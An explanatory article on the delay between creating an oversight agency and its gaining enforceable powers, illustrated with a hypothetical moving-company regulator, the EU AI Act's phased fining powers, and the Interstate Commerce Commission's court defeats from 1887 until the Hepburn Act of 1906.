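# The gap between founding an oversight agency and its gaining effective powers

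## What an agency needs before it can check a firm

An oversight agency is a public body that a government creates to watch private firms and make them change when they break the rules. Such agencies have overseen railroads, broadcasters, banks and stock exchanges, and since 2023 governments have been creating them to oversee AI developers. Years can pass between creating an agency and equipping it. In the meantime it may have commissioners and a budget but still be unable to change what any firm does. The best-known example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States founded in 1887 to oversee the railroads. *The governance of sector regulators*, a survey by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, counts the commission as an ancestor of today's independent regulators. A current example is the EU AI Office, the European Commission's unit for supervising the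 makers of large AI models.

An agency's founding is the date the law or decision creating it took effect. Its effective powers are powers that the courts uphold to find out what a firm does, order it to change, and impose serious penalties if it disobeys. The gap is the time between the two.

To have effective powers, an agency needs access to information, authority to issue orders, sanctions for disobedience, courts that uphold its actions, and enough skilled staff. Most of this list is widely accepted among people who design regulators. The Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Principles for the Governance of Regulators*, an online reference text, includes the authority to make final decisions, monitor compliance and apply sanctions, and lists adequate funding as a separate principle. The OECD, which surveyed 163 regulators in 47 countries, likewise considers enforcement and oversight powers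 key to whether regulation works. Courts belong on the list because a firm that dislikes an order can usually ask a judge to cancel it.

### One order, from complaint to penalty

An American regulatory commission has a handful of commissioners who lead a staff of lawyers, investigators and specialists. Congress creates the commission by statute and gives it its powers. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court as saying that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers power on it. The strongest commissions write rules for whole industries, hear cases against individual firms in-house, and sue in federal court.

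Suppose Congress has created a Moving Commission to oversee companies that move household furniture. This hypothetical agency has the powers that the Federal Trade Commission (2025), the American consumer protection and antitrust agency, describes in a memo on its own enforcement work.

Suppose a customer writes to the Moving Commission that Hartley Movers quoted her $2,000, then demanded another $900 to unload her furniture once it was on the truck. One letter proves little, and only Hartley's invoices can show how often this happens, so the commission issues a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony. Hartley refuses. The commission has no power to punish Hartley for refusing, so it has to ask a federal district court, a trial court, to order Hartley to comply. Hartley risks punishment for contempt only if it defies the judge's order.

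This is the normal arrangement in the United States. In a report that Congress ordered in 2000, the U.S. Department of Justice counted about 335 separate subpoena powers across the federal agencies and found that all of them depended on the courts for enforcement. Judges tend to side with the agency, asking little more than whether the inquiry falls within its authority and whether the demand is reasonably clear and relevant. But some of the statutes didn't say how to enforce a subpoena, and others made the agency go through the Attorney General, whose lawyers decide for themselves whether to go to court. Without a working power to get information, a Moving Commission would have to end its inquiry here, with only one letter and a suspicion to go on.

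The law can discourage firms from refusing to hand over information. If a firm ignores a Federal Trade Commission order to file a special report, it receives a notice and, after thirty days' grace, faces a penalty for each day it remains in default. Merger law goes further by barring companies from completing a large merger until a set period after they have supplied the documents the government requested. Delay then hurts the firm rather than the agency, which seems to put the investigator in a much better position.

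The court enforces the subpoena, and the invoices show that Hartley charged the surprise fee on 300 moves in a year. The commission now has "reason to believe" that Hartley broke the law, which is the threshold for formal charges. Hartley could settle by consenting to an order without admitting liability, but it contests the charges. An administrative law judge, an official who presides over hearings inside the agency, takes evidence in a trial-like hearing and recommends a decision. Hartley appeals to the commissioners, who hear argument and issue a cease-and-desist order, which requires Hartley to stop charging the fee. If the commission had no authority to issue orders, it could only publish a report, and the bad publicity might or might not shame Hartley into stopping.

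Hartley petitions a court of appeals, the tier between the trial courts and the Supreme Court, to set the order aside. There is no jury, and the judges work mainly from the record that the agency compiled. If they set the order aside, the commission will have nothing to enforce after perhaps two years of work. In this case they affirm it. The cease-and-desist order is now clearly a final order, meaning one that binds the firm after a set time unless the firm persuades a court to set it aside. For most Federal Trade Commission orders that time is 60 days, although the agency or a court can put the order on hold during an appeal.

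Hartley's drivers keep collecting the fee despite the order. The commission sues again, in a district court, and proves 300 new violations. The judge sets a civil penalty, which is a fine without a criminal conviction, of $5,000 for each violation, or $1.5 million in total, compared with $270,000 in fees. The judge also issues an injunction, a court's order to do or stop something, and Hartley can be punished for contempt if it disobeys. Hartley then gives up the fee, which the earlier order alone had not made it do.

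Staff matter at every step, and the number of investigators available to read invoices can also determine whether the same penalty deters violations. If the commission can prove only one violation in ten, a $5,000 penalty costs Hartley an average of $500 for each $900 fee, so Hartley still profits. If more investigators allow the commission to prove one in four, the average cost rises to $1,250 and Hartley loses money.

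### What courts can do to an order

Judicial review is a court's examination of whether an agency acted lawfully. It may or may not include hearing the facts again. Under the general American rules, as the Congressional Research Service describes them, a court usually waits until the agency has made a final decision with legal consequences. On questions of fact and policy, the judges ask whether the agency reasoned sensibly from the evidence, and they are not supposed to substitute their own preferences. Where a statute calls for a trial *de novo*, the court hears the case afresh without relying on the agency's findings, so the firm can use the agency's hearing as practice for the trial.

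From 1984 to 2024, American courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what the law means, though they may find an agency's experience persuasive. The Court also wants clear authorization from Congress when an agency acts on issues of great economic and political significance. A firm that thinks an agency's structure is unconstitutional can take that argument to a district court without first going through the agency's hearing.

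Penalties raise a further problem, because the US Constitution guarantees a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from imposing fines for securities fraud in its own hearings. In June 2026 the Court let a weaker kind of penalty stand. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million over its handling of customers' location data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the order survived because it was not binding. A company may ignore such an order without penalty or interest, and the agency may not hold the unpaid sum against it, until the Justice Department sues and wins before a jury. Because the department might choose not to sue, such a fine is legally closer to a warning that it may. The Congressional Research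 Service expects that more firms may now wait to see whether they are sued.

The European Union arranges these steps differently. An EU regulation is a law that binds in full and applies directly in every member state, so national parliaments don't need to pass their own versions, according to *European Union regulations*, a summary on the EU's official legal site, EUR-Lex. Some regulations, including the AI Act, let the European Commission, the EU's executive, punish firms itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task and be built into many products) up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for refusing to hand over information or give access to the model for testing. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send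 the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply.

The treaty text on EUR-Lex gives a firm that objects two months to sue. Its case goes to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, which mainly hears challenges to what EU institutions do, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *About the General Court*. Under *Article 278* of the same treaty, suing does not suspend the decision unless the court orders a suspension. The court can cancel, reduce or increase an AI Act fine, so an appeal carries some risk. A European provider has to sue to get out of a fine that already exists, whereas Hartley paid nothing until the Moving Commission had won a second lawsuit.

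### When the gap ends

Any claim about how long an agency waited for its powers depends on the date chosen as the end of the wait. Suppose the Moving Commission could at first only investigate and publish reports, and later gained the power to issue cease-and-desist orders.

| Date | What happens | Moving Commission | Gap, if it ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | The law creating the agency takes effect | 2001 | – |
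| Power written into law | The legislature passes an act granting the power | 2004 | 3 years |
| Power in force | The agency may lawfully use the power | 2005 | 4 years |
| First use | The agency uses it against a firm | 2007 | 6 years |
| First use upheld in court | Judges reject the firm's challenge | 2009 | 8 years |
| Routine use | The agency uses it regularly and firms plan around it | 2013 | 12 years |

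The length of the gap depends on what counts as gaining effective powers. The legislator who sponsored the 2004 act would say that the commission waited three years, while a customer who was still paying surprise fees in 2012 would say twelve. If powers must be "in a form the courts uphold", the gap ended in 2009. That definition works less well when no firm ever sues, because a power can be effective for years without a court ruling on it. The gap can also differ between powers, since an agency may be able to demand documents from its first day but wait decades before it can seek a fine.

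Two of these intervals are easy to overlook. The first is between a power's coming into force and its first use. The agency is usually free to do nothing during this time, because American courts generally leave the decision not to pursue a firm to the agency. The second is between the first court victory and routine use, and it depends heavily on whether the agency can use one victory against other firms. After winning a contested case over an unfair or deceptive practice, the Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties from other firms that knew of the ruling and continued the practice. It typically proves that they knew by showing that it sent them a copy. An agency without a similar shortcut has to beat firms one at a time or write a rule for the whole industry.

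### Four ways a gap arises

Some founding statutes let an agency inquire, advise and publish, but not issue orders. Only the legislature can add that power, and it may not try until there is a scandal or an election.

In other cases the statute appears to grant the power, but a court reads it narrowly. In a 2023 ruling on student debt, for example, the Supreme Court held that authority to "waive or modify" loan rules did not extend to canceling some $430 billion of loans. An agency may have acted on its own reading for years before a judge rejects it. It can then appeal, try a different legal route or go back to the legislature, all of which take time.

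A gap can also be deliberate, when the law sets a later start date. *What do 'enter into force' and 'applicability' mean in the Cover Regulation?* (2018), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), explains that an EU regulation begins to exist as law when it enters into force, but its rules become mandatory on its date of applicability, which can be later. Under *Article 113* of the AI Act, the chapter on general-purpose AI models applied from 2 August 2025, but the power to fine their providers applied only from 2 August 2026, so for a year the providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce with fines. Firms and regulators can plan around a gap like this if the date holds, but legislators can move it, as they did in 2026 when they postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

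Finally, an agency may have the power to check a firm but lack the staff and money to use it. Freeman and Jacobs, in *Structural Deregulation* (2021), argue that an agency's staffing, leadership, resources, expertise and reputation largely determine whether it can carry out its legal tasks, and that a president can weaken all of these without repealing any rules. Leaving posts empty is much harder to see than repealing a rule, and harder still to challenge in court, so this kind of gap can reopen decades after an agency first closed it. In February 2025 they applied the argument to the new administration in *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'*.

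If a commission's statute requires a quorum, a minimum number of members for a valid decision, the commission can't make decisions when too many seats are empty. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that the Senate can cause this by declining to confirm nominees. Presidents have also gained more influence over who fills the seats, because the Supreme Court held in June 2026 that the president may dismiss Federal Trade Commission members without giving a reason. Members of dozens of similar commissions have probably lost their protection from such dismissal too.

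## The Interstate Commerce Commission loses its authority in court, 1887–1905

Before 1887 no federal agency supervised American railroads, and shippers complained mostly about prices. Where two lines served the same city, they competed for freight and charged less. A small town usually had only one line, which could charge more for a short trip than it charged city merchants for a longer one over the same track. Big shippers also bargained for rebates, or refunds of part of the listed price. According to the short history in the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, farmers suffered most because they shipped too little to bargain.

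Several states already had railroad commissions, which followed two main models. The Massachusetts board, founded in 1869, was mostly advisory. If it found a railroad breaking the law, it wrote to the company, and if the violation continued, it reported the facts to the state's attorney general. Charles Francis Adams Jr., its best-known member, relied mainly on publicity to influence the railroads. The board could set only one price, the charge for carrying milk. Illinois law instead required the state's commissioners to draw up a schedule of maximum rates for every railroad in the state.

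The advisory model may not have been as weak as it sounds. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a history by the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, argues that the two kinds of commission differed little in practice. Rothbard wanted to show that railroads welcomed regulation, but he cites a Senate committee that had looked at Massachusetts and concluded that railroad managers obeyed the board out of self-interest. Presumably they expected the legislature to treat them worse if they didn't.

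State commissions of either kind were limited by law in what they could regulate. The Wabash railroad charged 15 cents per 100 pounds to carry freight to New York from Peoria, Illinois, and 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer to New York. Illinois law forbade charging more for the shorter trip, but in October 1886 the Supreme Court ruled in *Wabash v. Illinois* that a state could not regulate the price of a shipment that crossed its borders, even for the miles inside the state. Only Congress had that power, and it had not yet used it.

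### A commission built like a court

Congress had been arguing about railroad bills for years. John Reagan, a Texas Democrat in the House, wanted a statute that listed forbidden practices and let shippers enforce it in the ordinary courts, without a commission. Shelby Cullom, a Republican senator from Illinois, wanted a commission that could weigh each case under looser rules. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* credits the 1886 report of Cullom's committee with swaying Congress, though members were unsure what the law would do.

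The final Act combined the two bills. Reagan's bill supplied the bans on rebates, on pooling (agreements between railroads to share traffic or earnings) and on charging more for a shorter haul than for a longer one over the same line. Cullom's bill supplied a commission of five members. The Act also limited the short-haul ban to hauls made "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions". Ten years later, the commission lost most of its power to enforce the ban because of that phrase.

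Opponents of Cullom's bill had objected that only courts should judge disputes between private parties, and his side responded by making the commission more like a court. In February 1885, the *Chicago Tribune* remarked that it was in fact a court for trying certain railroad offenses. Under the Act, the commission's forms had to follow those of the federal courts as closely as possible, and its members drew their salaries in the same manner as judges. President Grover Cleveland chose lawyers as commissioners, and the first chairman, Thomas Cooley, had been chief justice of Michigan. The resemblance helped to answer the objection in Congress, but it may have hurt the commission later, because the judges who reviewed its work saw something like a lower trial court, and trial courts don't set future prices.

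Anyone could complain to the commission, including a town or a farmers' society, and the complainant did not have to show a personal loss. The commission sent the complaint to the railroad, which could fix the problem or answer the complaint. If it answered, the commissioners investigated and wrote a report of the facts. They could subpoena witnesses and papers. If they found a violation, they sent the railroad a notice to cease and desist.

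So far this is close to what happened to Hartley Movers, the hypothetical firm in the previous section, but Hartley had to ask a court to set the order aside, or the order would bind it. A railroad that disliked an order in 1890 could ignore it. The commission then had to sue in a federal circuit court, which at the time was a trial court. The judge had to treat the commission's report as *prima facie* evidence, meaning that its facts stood unless the railroad produced evidence against them. If the judge agreed with the commission, he could issue an injunction and make the railroad pay up to $500 for each day it disobeyed. Willful violations of the Act were also crimes, with fines of up to $5,000, but those fines required a prosecutor and a conviction.

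The commission was founded on 4 February 1887, when the sections of the Act that created it took effect. The commissioners organized themselves on 31 March, and the railroads' new duties began on 5 April. Congress appropriated $100,000 for the first full year. The commission estimated that the Act covered about 500 operating companies, in a country with nearly 138,000 miles of track.

The commission's power to enforce its orders went untested in its first eight months. In their first annual report, dated 1 December 1887, the commissioners wrote that every railroad they had ordered to change had filed notice that it had complied. A reader at the time could reasonably have concluded that the commission had effective powers from the start, but these railroads had chosen to cooperate.

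### Witnesses who would not answer

The Commission's first serious loss in court concerned its access to information. Rebates were secret, known only to the railroad that paid them and the shipper who received them, both of whom might have broken the law. Under the Act, a witness could not refuse to testify on the ground that the answer might incriminate him, but prosecutors could not use his testimony against him in a criminal trial.

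Charles Counselman, a Chicago grain dealer, refused to tell a federal grand jury whether railroads had carried his grain for less than their published rates. The Supreme Court sided with him in *Counselman v. Hitchcock* in January 1892, holding that a promise not to use a man's own words against him was too little protection, since prosecutors could still use his answers to find other evidence. The commission's witnesses had the same limited protection, so they could now refuse to answer too.

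Congress responded fairly quickly, and in February 1893 it gave the commission's witnesses full immunity from prosecution over anything they testified about. Witnesses challenged that law too, and the Supreme Court did not uphold it until March 1896, by five votes to four. The commission's power to question people about rebates was therefore missing or in doubt for more than four years after the *Counselman* ruling.

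The commission won *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Brimson*, though the case often appears in lists of its defeats. The commissioners were investigating whether several small railroads were really arms of the Illinois Steel Company, which would have let the company pay itself a kind of rebate. William Brimson, who ran some of those railroads, refused to answer their questions. The circuit court would not punish him and two others because it considered the relevant part of the Act unconstitutional. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 26 May 1894, with three justices dissenting. The commission could therefore use the courts to make witnesses answer, but it had to go to court each time, as American agencies still do. Brimson had held up the inquiry for about two years.

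### The second trial

The Act did not make clear how circuit courts should treat the commission's findings when a railroad refused an order. The courts took new evidence and decided the whole dispute again, though they could have accepted the commission's findings of fact and checked only whether it had followed the law. A railroad could therefore withhold its best evidence at the commission's hearing, lose, ignore the order, and present the evidence when the commission sued.

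In October 1889 the James and Mayer Buggy Company of Cincinnati complained about the price of shipping buggies to Georgia. Three connecting railroads charged $1.07 per 100 pounds to Atlanta, 474 miles away, and the same to Augusta, 645 miles away. They charged $1.37 to Social Circle, a small station on the route between the two. The company therefore paid 30 cents more to ship to Social Circle than to Augusta, although the trip was 119 miles shorter.

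In June 1891 the commission ordered the railroads to charge no more to Social Circle than to Augusta. It also found the $1.07 rate to Atlanta too high and capped it at $1. The only witness on whether the Atlanta rate was reasonable had been the vice president of one of the railroads. The commissioners pointed out that freight to Birmingham, Alabama, about as far away, cost only 89 cents.

The railroads refused to obey either part of the order, and the commission sued. In court the railroads gave an explanation for the Birmingham rate that the commissioners had apparently never heard. It had been $1.08 until a new railroad from Memphis opened and competition forced it down to 89 cents. The comparison with Atlanta no longer proved much, and the circuit court dismissed the commission's entire case. A court of appeals restored the part of the order about Social Circle but agreed with the circuit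 court about Atlanta.

On 30 March 1896, in *Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company v. Interstate Commerce Commission*, the U.S. Supreme Court criticized the railroads for withholding most of their evidence until they reached court, since Congress had evidently meant the commission to hear the facts. But the justices added that both sides could present new evidence in court. The railroads therefore faced no penalty for withholding evidence from the commission and had every reason to do it again.

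The commission won the part of the case about relative prices six years and five months after the buggy company complained. On the Atlanta rate, the justices could have stopped at the finding that $1.07 was reasonable, but they also wrote that they found nothing in the Act that gave the commission power to set rates.

### The maximum rate case

By then the commission had a much bigger order waiting in the courts. Merchants' associations in Cincinnati and Chicago had complained that freight from their cities to the South cost far more per mile than freight from New York and the rest of the East. The railroads and steamship lines had an agreement that divided the territory. First-class freight to Knoxville, Tennessee, cost about 0.13 cents per 100 pounds per mile from New York and about 0.26 cents from Cincinnati, based on the railroads' own mileage figures, which counted three miles by water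 as one mile by rail.

On 29 May 1894, three days after it won *Brimson*, the commission ordered the railroads to lower these prices by 10 July. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company* reproduces the order in full. It set 96 maximum rates, covering six classes of freight from each of the two cities to eight southern towns. The maximums from Cincinnati to Atlanta ranged from 86 cents per 100 pounds for first-class goods to 27 cents for sixth-class goods. The table compares some first-class maximums with what the railroads charged. The two Knoxville charges come from the commission's lawyers, and the Atlanta charge is the $1.07 from the buggy case, which the railroads had refused to lower.

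| First-class freight, per 100 pounds | Railroads' rate | Commission's maximum | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati to Knoxville | 76 cents | 53 cents | 30% |
| Chicago to Knoxville | $1.16 | 93 cents | 20% |
| Cincinnati to Atlanta | $1.07 | 86 cents | 20% |

A Cincinnati merchant who sent a ton of first-class goods to Knoxville paid $15.20. Under the order he would have paid at most $10.60.

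The railroads ignored the order, and the commission sued. On 8 October 1896, Judge Sage dismissed the suit in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, N. O. & T. P. R. Co.* He reasoned that setting a maximum rate meant dictating one of the most important terms of a contract between a railroad and its customer, and that Congress had not expressly given the commission that power. He also thought Congress could not have done so, because the Constitution did not allow a commission to have legislative power.

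The commission appealed, and the court of appeals asked the Supreme Court whether the commission had the power to make the order. George Edmunds, who had been a senator when Congress passed the Act, argued for the commission. The Act required every charge to be reasonable and made the commission responsible for enforcing it. Edmunds argued that nobody could enforce such a rule without deciding what a reasonable charge is. If the commissioners could only tell a railroad that its present price was too high, their order would be little more than a moral lecture. In another brief that year, he gave the example of a railroad that charges a dollar for a service worth 50 cents. If the commission can only forbid the dollar charge, the railroad may charge 99 cents until someone brings a new complaint.

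The Supreme Court ruled on 24 May 1897 that the commission had no power to set rates. Justice David Brewer wrote that the power to set prices for a whole industry was so large that a grant of it was "never to be implied". He quoted several states' railroad laws to show that legislatures granted this power explicitly when they meant to. Illinois law, for example, told commissioners to make "a schedule of reasonable maximum rates", and the federal Act had no similar wording. The commission had treated judging whether past charges were reasonable and setting future ones as a single task, but Brewer held that the first was judicial and the second legislative.

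Two of Brewer's other arguments are harder to dismiss. The Act let a railroad raise its published rates on ten days' notice and lower them on three, without approval, which makes little sense if the commission could fix those rates by order. The commission could also open cases on its own initiative against many railroads at once. If it could set 96 rates in one order, it could set every interstate freight rate in the country in another, and Brewer reasoned that Congress would surely have mentioned such a power. He also cited a July 1887 decision in which the commissioners themselves had written that they had no power to make rates generally.

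Brewer's reading of the text was probably the stronger one, although Nebraska's supreme court had found a rate-setting power in a state law copied largely from the federal one. Brewer replied that Nebraska's law was worded more broadly. His answer to Edmunds is much weaker. He listed the commission's other duties, such as preventing rebates and making railroads publish their rates, and suggested that enforcing these would tend to keep prices reasonable. But a railroad could meet both requirements and still charge every merchant in Cincinnati 76 cents.

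The justices did not adopt Judge Sage's view of the Constitution. Brewer wrote that Congress could have set the rates itself or given the job to a subordinate body. Congress could therefore have restored the power at any time with a clearly worded statute, but it didn't do so until the Hepburn Act of 1906.

The courts took five days less than three years to dispose of the order, and most of that time passed before the first judge ruled. Meanwhile, the railroads could go on charging what they liked. No one knew for certain that the commission lacked the power until ten years and three months after its founding. For part of that decade, shippers, commissioners and some railroads had acted as if it had that power.

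### Troy and Montgomery

The commission could still enforce the ban on charging more for a shorter haul. It lost most of that power in November 1897, in a case that the merchants of Troy, Alabama, had started in June 1892. Troy competed for trade with Montgomery, a larger city 52 miles farther along the Alabama Midland Railway. Shipping cotton to the Atlantic ports cost 47 cents per 100 pounds from Troy but 40 cents from Montgomery, even though the Montgomery cotton passed through Troy on the way. Shipping phosphate rock in the other direction cost $3.22 a ton to Troy but $3.00 to Montgomery, again by way of Troy.

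In August 1893 the commission ordered the railroads to stop charging Troy more than Montgomery on these shipments, but they ignored the order. The commission sued, and both sides argued the facts again. The trial judge dismissed the suit, saying that the case before him "is not the case as it was made before the Commission".

The railroads argued that Montgomery had competition and Troy had very little. Several lines served Montgomery, and boats could carry its goods down the Alabama River to the sea at Mobile. Few goods went by river, but the railroads had to keep their prices low enough to stop shippers from switching to boats. In *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Alabama Midland Railway Company*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that such competition could make the "circumstances and conditions" of the two towns different, in which case the ban did not apply.

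This argument has some merit. If the law had forced the railroads to charge both towns the same, they might have raised Montgomery's price and lost some of its traffic without helping Troy. But competition was the usual reason long hauls were cheap. Railroads charged small towns more because those towns had no alternative, and now that was a legal excuse for doing it. The Court left the commission some room, since competition would not justify every difference in price. However, whether it justified a particular difference was a question of fact, and the courts could decide the facts again.

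The justices also confirmed that courts could hear new evidence and decide a case on all the evidence, with the commission's findings as a starting point. The commission had argued that courts should ask only whether it had misread the law or exceeded its powers.

Justice John Marshall Harlan, who had also dissented alone in the maximum rate case, wrote that the commission could still make reports and protests but had been "shorn, by judicial interpretation, of authority to do anything of an effective character". This slightly overstated the loss, since the commission could still demand information from railroads and act against rebates. Its remaining powers were much like those of the Massachusetts board, except that a railroad that ignored the commission had less reason to fear the legislature.

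| Case | Commission's order | Supreme Court ruling | Time between | Result for the commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Circle | June 1891 | March 1896 | 4 years 9 months | Won on the short haul, lost on the Atlanta rate |
| Maximum rates | May 1894 | May 1897 | 3 years | Lost |
| Alabama Midland | August 1893 | November 1897 | 4 years 3 months | Lost |

Delays like these would have hampered even a commission that won every case. If railroads could resist each order for three or four years, only a shipper with a great deal at stake would bother to complain. And if the order could only forbid the existing price, as the 1897 ruling implied, the railroad could lower it by one cent and the shipper might have to file a new complaint.

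### How many cases the commission lost

The commission lost most of its Supreme Court cases between 1887 and 1905, but the count that histories of the period often repeat, 15 losses in 16 cases, doesn't match the cases themselves. Landry and Stone, in *The Trans-Missouri Case*, a scholarly article on railroads and antitrust law, say the Court upheld the commission only once in its first decade, in *United States v. Trans-Missouri Freight Association* (1897). That is an odd choice, because the case was a government antitrust suit and there was no commission order to enforce. The encyclopedia entry *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway* also counts one success, but for the years 1897 to 1906.

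By 1905 the commission had won at least two cases outright and part of a third. It won *Brimson* in 1894 and *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Baird* in 1904, in which the Court made coal-carrying railroads hand over contracts. It also won the Social Circle half of the buggy case in 1896. *Brimson* and *Baird* were about getting information, so the famous figure may come from someone who counted only disputes over rates and ignored the partial victory.

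The commission suffered a long run of defeats on rates. In 1896, on the same day as the buggy decision, the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a ruling that had upheld an order on the price of carrying imported goods inland. In 1901 it left another order unenforced, although it let the commission investigate the same questions again. In 1902 it rejected an order about a charge for delivering livestock to the Chicago stockyards. As late as May 1906 the commission lost *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Lake Shore and Michigan Southern Railway Company* because the justices split evenly, which left a lower court's decision against it in place. The safest conclusion is that the commission usually won when it asked for information and almost always lost when it asked for lower prices.

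### What the railroads wanted to keep

Some railroad lawyers saw the value of a weak commission well before its major defeats in court. In December 1892, Charles Perkins, the president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad, was interested in getting rid of the commission, and the Boston lawyer Richard Olney advised him against trying. Olney wrote that an attempt would probably fail, and that if the railroads complained that the commission was useless, Congress might give it the powers it lacked. He argued that the commission satisfied the public's demand for government supervision while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He also expected commissioners to come to share the railroads' point of view as the commission aged.

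The letter is one lawyer's advice to one client, written almost six years after Congress passed the Act, so it does not prove that railroads wanted a toothless commission from the start, as some writers claim. But about ten weeks later Olney became Attorney General, and the Act made federal prosecutors under the Attorney General's direction responsible for the commission's enforcement suits. His letter also suggests why the gap between an agency's founding and its gaining effective powers can last. A commission that looks active takes some of the pressure off Congress, and the firms it oversees may prefer it to whatever would replace it.

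The only substantial improvement to the law before 1906 was the Elkins Act of February 1903. Railroad executives supported it because rebates cost them money, and large shippers could get rebates by playing railroads against each other. Under the old law, prosecutors could punish a railroad's officers and agents but not the company itself, and they generally had to show that another shipper had paid more for the same service. The Elkins Act made any departure from the published rate an offense. Both the railroad and any shipper who knowingly took a rebate could be fined $1,000 to $20,000, and courts could issue injunctions against the practice.

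The Elkins Act did not limit how high a published rate could be. A railroad that listed a rate of 76 cents to Knoxville now risked a large fine if it secretly charged a favored customer 60 cents, but it was obeying the law if it charged everybody 76 cents, even if the commissioners thought 53 cents was the most it should charge. The commissioners still couldn't set a maximum rate, and a railroad could ignore their orders until they sued and argued the facts again. Gordon's *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)* reports that abuses continued despite the Elkins Act, and in December 1905 President Theodore Roosevelt again asked Congress for a stronger law.

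## The Hepburn Act of 1906 and what the new railroad powers changed

Freight rates began to rise around 1900, after falling for most of the late nineteenth century, and the commission could do little for shippers who complained. In December 1905 Hugo Meyer, an economist at the University of Chicago, told the American Economic Association that railroads had won 32 of the 35 disputes over the commission's rate orders that reached federal court. Meyer thought the courts were right. *When Law and Economics Was a Dangerous Subject* (Giocoli, 2015) explains the economics behind this view. Most of a railroad's costs are fixed, so a low price on competitive traffic between big cities still helps pay for the track. Arthur Hadley, who later taught at Yale, had argued in 1885 that a small town might have no railroad at all without that traffic. This is a good reason to let railroads charge different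 prices in different places, but it doesn't show that the price in a town with only one railroad was as low as it could have been.

Most economists favored regulation, and by 1906 so did both parties. John Bankhead, an Alabama Democrat, reminded the House that Democratic platforms had demanded a stronger Interstate Commerce Commission in 1896, 1900 and 1904, while Republican platforms had ignored the question (Congressional Record, 1906). Roosevelt, a Republican, took up the demand in his annual messages of 1904 and 1905. He wanted the commission to be able to replace an unreasonable rate with a new one, which would apply at once and stay in force unless a court reversed it.

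The railroads hired lawyers and publicists to fight the idea. According to TR Library's *Railroad Regulation*, Roosevelt's supporters included Western farmers, who wanted lower rates, and Eastern merchants, who wanted to stop their competitors from getting secret rebates. William Hepburn, an Iowa Republican, brought the bill to the House floor with his committee's unanimous approval. Bankhead thought the bill gave the commission all the power Congress could give, and said the courts would be to blame if it disappointed people.

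### What the Senate left undecided

The Senate fought mainly over how far courts could review the commission's rate orders. Conservatives led by Nelson Aldrich of Rhode Island wanted judges to decide for themselves whether a rate was reasonable, which would have kept the second trial that had delayed the commission's orders in the 1890s. Roosevelt's allies wanted judges to consider only whether the commission had stayed within its authority and the Constitution.

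The senators settled on wording that both sides could accept because it didn't decide the question. The final Act allowed railroads to sue in the circuit courts to "enjoin, set aside, annul, or suspend" an order, but it didn't say on what grounds a judge could do so. Only three senators voted against the bill.

The final Act also dropped the words "in its judgment" from the House bill's instruction that the commission prescribe a reasonable rate. The change may have mattered because it allowed a railroad to argue that reasonableness was a fact for the court to find. Under the House wording, a judge could hardly have asked more than whether the commissioners really thought the rate reasonable.

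### What the Act changed

The Hepburn Act's official title is *An Act To amend an Act entitled "An Act to regulate commerce"*. Roosevelt signed it on 29 June 1906, and Congress then postponed the date it took effect to 28 August.

The commissioners could now set a maximum rate for the future if they found, after a full hearing, that a railroad's existing rate was unreasonable. The Supreme Court had refused to find this power in the 1887 Act. A railroad could no longer answer an order by cutting its rate by one cent and waiting for the next complaint. But the commissioners could set a maximum rate only after someone complained, their order could last no more than two years, and they could not set minimum rates.

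The commission chose the date an order took effect, at least thirty days away, and the order stayed in force unless the commission or a court suspended it. A railroad that knowingly disobeyed owed $5,000 for each offense, and each day counted as a separate offense. Its officers and agents faced the same penalty. Under the 1887 Act, a railroad could owe at most $500 a day, and only after a judge had ordered it to obey. The railroads that ignored the maximum rate order of 1894 for three years paid no penalty. At $5,000 a day, three years of disobedience would have cost a railroad about $5.5 million.

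The government had to bring a civil suit to collect the money, but it didn't need a criminal conviction. The commission or an injured shipper could also ask a circuit court for an injunction. The court had to grant it if the commission's order was "regularly made and duly served" and the railroad was disobeying it.

Before 1906, a railroad could ignore an order, and the old rate stayed in place while the commission sued. Under the new act, a railroad owed more money for each day it disobeyed, so one that objected to an order had to go to court itself, and quickly. It could ask a judge to suspend the order while the case went on, but the judge first had to give the commission at least five days' notice and hold a hearing. Appeals went straight to the Supreme Court, where they took priority over all but criminal cases.

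The Hepburn Act shifted the task of suing to the railroads, and a party that sues normally has to make its case. TR Library says the Act reversed the burden of proof, so that railroads had to prove the commission's rate unreasonable, but the Act contains no such rule. Congress put the burden of proof on railroads only in 1910, and only for rate increases.

The Act also let the commission prescribe the form of every account and record that a railroad kept, and send its own examiners to inspect them at any time. Keeping a second set of books became illegal, refusing an inspection carried a penalty of $500 a day, and anyone who falsified the books risked one to three years in prison. For the first time, the commission could compare railroads' costs without relying on the figures each chose to present. Roosevelt announced in a May 1907 speech that the commission had ordered railroads to standardize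 their accounts from 1 July, according to a summary on the blog dwkcommentaries, *President Theodore Roosevelt's "Decoration Day" Speech About the Railroads*.

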